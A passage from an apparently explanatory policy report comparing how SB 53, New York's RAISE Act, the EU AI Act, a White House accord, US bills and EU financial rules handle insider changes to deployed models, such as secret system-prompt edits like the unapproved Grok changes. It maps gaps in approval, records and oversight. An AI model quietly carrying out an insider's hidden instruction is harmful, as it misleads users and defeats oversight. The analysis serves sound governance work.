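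SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously, but if only two engineers know about a hidden instruction, the chief executive has an even chance of guessing which one reported it. Laws can do little about the size of the team, but a company that shares knowledge of its systems with more staff also makes it safer to report misuse.

### What AI laws require about changes and records

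California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. The law does not require two-person approval and has no rule on who may edit a system prompt.

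But because companies have to follow their own frameworks, they can make a promise enforceable by including it. If a developer's framework said that no one could change a deployed model alone, a breach would violate SB 53, and the law would protect any employee it covers who reported the breach to the attorney general. Without such a promise, the state might never learn of such a change. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but tampering with a model counts only if it altered the weights and caused death or injury. The unapproved edits to Grok would have met neither condition.

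New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under amendments agreed by lawmakers, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office to oversee developers. It has no rule on prompts or dependence on key staff.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, though the most relevant duties have not started.

| Text | Who may change a model | Records | Dependence on key staff |
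|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Companies describe how they protect unreleased weights; no approval rule | Unredacted copies of published documents for five years | Nothing |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Adequate security for the most powerful models; no approval rule | Up-to-date technical documentation | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Regular review of who has access to unreleased weights; fewer people with the least protected access | Safety documentation for ten years | Staff and resources to manage risks; nothing on departures |
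| AI Act, high-risk systems | Written procedures for managing changes; no approval rule | Automatic logs for at least six months, documentation for ten years | Competent, trained people to oversee the system; no minimum number |

Developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks (GPT and Claude are examples), can sign the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code also calls for them to screen staff who could reach unreleased weights. Under the code, access counts as safer when fewer people have it. This is right for theft, but the code doesn't require companies to check whether those few people could cope if one of them resigned. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

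Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include those that decide who gets public benefits and those that set health insurance prices. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported in July. Once in force, the rules will require a high-risk system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it. This requirement does not cover an engineer acting on a director's instructions, because the engineer is an authorised insider.

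The AI Act contains one two-person rule. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. No similar rule applies to a change in the software that finds the match.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is supposed to be "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it covers protection against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's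 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could affect practical control more than the rest of the accord, because they would be a natural place to require that two people approve every change to a live system, a specific rule that auditors could check.

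A company that missed the deadlines would get bad publicity and annoy the White House, but it would not be fined. Congress could change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

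- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people in unintended ways.

The power to block a model is the strongest outside check in any of these proposals, but it is poorly suited to small changes. A regulator who has approved a model has no reason to review it again when someone edits its system prompt, unless the rules treat the edit as a new release. If they did, companies would need permission for thousands of harmless changes a year. The resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could sample changes as they happen, and unlike METR, they would have a legal right to be on site. The liability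 rule is less promising here, because a model that carries out its owner's secret instruction is doing what someone intended.

Legislators can regulate changes without approving each one, as European financial law does. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. The detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. Business continuity plans must also consider the loss of critical staff and attacks by insiders. The rules don't specifically mention language models, but a system prompt presumably counts as part of a computer system. If the health insurer were in Europe, someone other than Ana would already have to approve her new sentence, and the company would need a plan for losing both her and Ben. None of the AI laws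 requires as much of the company that trained the model.
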